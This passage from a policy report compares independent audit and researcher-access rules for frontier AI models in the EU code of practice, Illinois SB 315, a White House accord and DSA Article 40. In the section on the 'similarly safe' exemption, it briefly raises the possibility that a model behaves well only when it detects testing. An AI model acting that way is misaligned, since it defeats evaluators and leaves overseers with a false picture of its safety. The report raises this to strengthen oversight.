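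The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers have to test these models and reduce the dangers they find. The Commission's enforcement powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can also appoint independent experts to test a model. This is the strongest access power in the table, but researchers can't invoke it themselves.

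The code of practice describes one way to comply with the Act. Developers may comply in other ways, and Meta declined to sign the code in 2025. The drafters had discussed dropping the requirement for independent external evaluation, but the final version made it mandatory, according to *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The requirement applies only to companies that chose to sign the code.

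According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a signatory can also skip the external evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator.

The "similarly safe" exemption saves evaluators from repeating weeks of work for a minor update. But the comparison depends partly on benchmark scores, and a model that behaves well because it detects signs of testing may look as safe as its predecessor. The other exemption, for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator, is realistic because few organisations are qualified. Developers could easily abuse it by starting their search a week before release, so under the code they are expected to start early.

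Charnock and colleagues pointed out that the code doesn't define "appropriate" access and proposed their levels AL1 to AL3 partly to fill that gap. Until the Commission settles the meaning, developers and evaluators can disagree about whether an API key is appropriate.

The code's rules for models already on the market come closer to a sign-up process. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, and to publish criteria for judging applications. They also agree not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and not to retaliate over published findings if the evaluators keep to certain rules. An academic could apply under these terms, which amount to a safe harbour with free access. However, the "similarly safe" exemption applies here too, and the access is meant for monitoring systemic risk,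 so an evaluator studying whether a model could help someone make a pathogen would have a good case, but one studying whether it understood word order would not.

### Illinois, California and New York

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and puts its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must each publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as certain ways a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. From 2028, each must also hire an independent auditor every year.

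The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of such models. The auditor and developer can't have any financial ties except the fee, which can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before its signing. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A voluntary evaluator has no guarantee that the public will see anything.

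Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues write that it covers the developer's compliance with the law's obligations, while DLA Piper (2026) limits it to the section on frameworks. Under the narrower reading, the auditor would mainly check whether the company did what it had promised. If a company's framework included a promise to test before every release whether the model could help with biological weapons, the auditor would confirm that the company ran the tests, but wouldn't necessarily repeat them or judge whether they were hard enough.

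It is also unclear whether the auditor can use the model. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. An auditor could argue that "materials" includes a model checkpoint, but the word more naturally suggests documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

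The fines are small for companies of this size. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a $3 million penalty would be 0.03% of revenue, while the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act would be $300 million. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so a researcher who thought an audit inadequate could complain but not sue.

California and New York don't require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's legislature passed a bill requiring annual audits, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The laws the two states did enact require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California also requires these developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments. Illinois has the same rule,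 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This disclosure is useful to readers of a transparency report, but a developer can comply by stating that no outsider took part.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). If companies regularly gave the full 30 days, government testers would have far longer than the week or less they had with Claude Opus 4.6.

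On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. It describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
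- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might eventually follow. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

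The accord had no dates until officials met the companies on 3 December, with SpaceX now representing xAI. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that no date applies to the audit itself. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring an auditor before the auditor had examined anything.

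The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warned that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the criticism holds regardless of who makes it. The terms also don't specify what the auditor may see. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord doesn't commit the companies to publishing the results.

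How much this matters depends on the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic's criteria require expertise and independence, and rule out evaluators that hold equity in the company. Accenture, however, has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, under which it helps clients adopt Claude. A separate team with strict internal rules might still do honest work, but a financial auditor with such a partnership would face hard questions about its independence, and the accord does not settle them.

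The term "an external auditor" could cover the assessors in OpenAI's pilots, METR's team at Anthropic and a contractor who reads a few policies. The public would have to study each contract to tell them apart.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

Five of the six companies had made similar promises before, so their record gives some idea of what to expect. In July 2023, seven companies agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which included security testing before release, partly by independent experts. Nine more companies joined later.

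In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all sixteen companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offered rewards for reports of flaws, and searched for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

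The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Of the other companies that later signed the accord, Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Meta 67% and Nvidia 50%.

On third-party reporting, the average score was only 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. The companies earned 11 of the 32 points available across two questions, so three must have earned both points and five must have earned one. Wang and colleagues found the low scores surprising, because a company that offers rewards for finding flaws has good reason to advertise those rewards.

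A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, so some companies may have kept promises without publicising it. This is more likely for protecting model weights, where secrecy has a purpose, than for running a reward scheme. However, the test for third-party reporting was easy to pass. A company earned full marks by offering rewards and including its AI systems in its bug bounty programme, and neither gives researchers an unreleased model or a stable version to study.

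Wang and colleagues blamed both the companies and the design of the commitments, which were vaguely worded and did not require companies to report on what they had done. They recommended precise commitments that the public could verify, for instance through a progress report after six months. The accord sets precise December deadlines for companies to hire an auditor, but its description of the auditor's work is as vague as the 2023 commitments.

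### Researchers' right to data from online platforms

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits with those in the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. That act also contains something Illinois did not copy. Under Article 40, researchers can obtain data from the largest platforms and search engines even if the company would rather not share it. For data that isn't public, such as internal records of how a platform recommends videos, the process has five steps:

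1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, either in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland, or in the researcher's own country. In the second case the local regulator makes a first assessment and passes it on.
2. The regulator in the platform's country checks the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They must need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and must promise to publish their results free of charge.
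3. If the application passes, the regulator sends the platform a formal request with a deadline.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously weaken security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days.
5. The platform provides the data, and the researcher carries out the study and publishes it.

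Researchers can request publicly visible platform data, such as public posts, through a simpler process. They apply directly to the company, and researchers at nonprofit bodies are also eligible.

The right has been slow to take effect. The act applied in full from February 2024, but researchers had to wait another 20 months for the detailed rules on non-public data. Access to public data has also been disputed. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made applications too burdensome. That December it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine showed that a company can't simply ignore the rule, but it came two years after the Commission had opened its investigation, which would be too late for a researcher who wanted to study posts about an election while it was happening.

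### Whether Article 40 could fit AI models

Some AI products may already fall under Article 40. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, well above the 45 million threshold for designation as a very large search engine. Designation would let vetted researchers request existing data about the service's risks, which might show how often it sent users to false medical advice. It would not give them a right to run experiments, although researchers who study a model usually need to ask it new questions.

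The process itself would transfer fairly well. A regulator chooses the researchers, so a company can't turn down a critic without explanation. It can still protect its secrets, but must give a permitted reason and propose another way to meet the request. This is close to the independent selection that Harrington and Vermeulen wanted for AI research.

The law's purpose is a bigger obstacle, because Article 40 covers risks such as illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children. A false claim that a model understands language would rarely qualify. The law's threshold also depends on user numbers, and a model that its developer has announced but not released has no users. Alexander couldn't have applied for non-public data, because he wasn't affiliated with a research organisation.

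Advertising law covers claims about what a product can do. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general content. In the settlement, Workado agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence. But a scientist can only complain about a claim, not demand the evidence for it as the regulator can. A phrase like "a deep level of language understanding" is also much harder to test in court than a percentage, and Google was not selling Imagen when it described the model that way.

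A law could combine the two by giving vetted researchers a right to test specific claims a company had published about its model. Under such a law, Thrush would have sent a regulator Winoground's 800 captions and a plan for judging the pictures. Google could have replied within 15 days that it didn't want strangers using Imagen, and offered to generate the pictures itself from a fixed version of the model. Thrush would then have received every picture without Google giving up control of Imagen.

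Such a law would have to limit which claims qualify, since a single paper may contain dozens. It would also need a faster regulator, because if a dispute took as long as the one with X, the developer might have retired the model before anyone tested it. A European law would be hard to apply to Imagen as it was in 2022, when an American company had described the model in a paper but not offered it to anyone in the EU.
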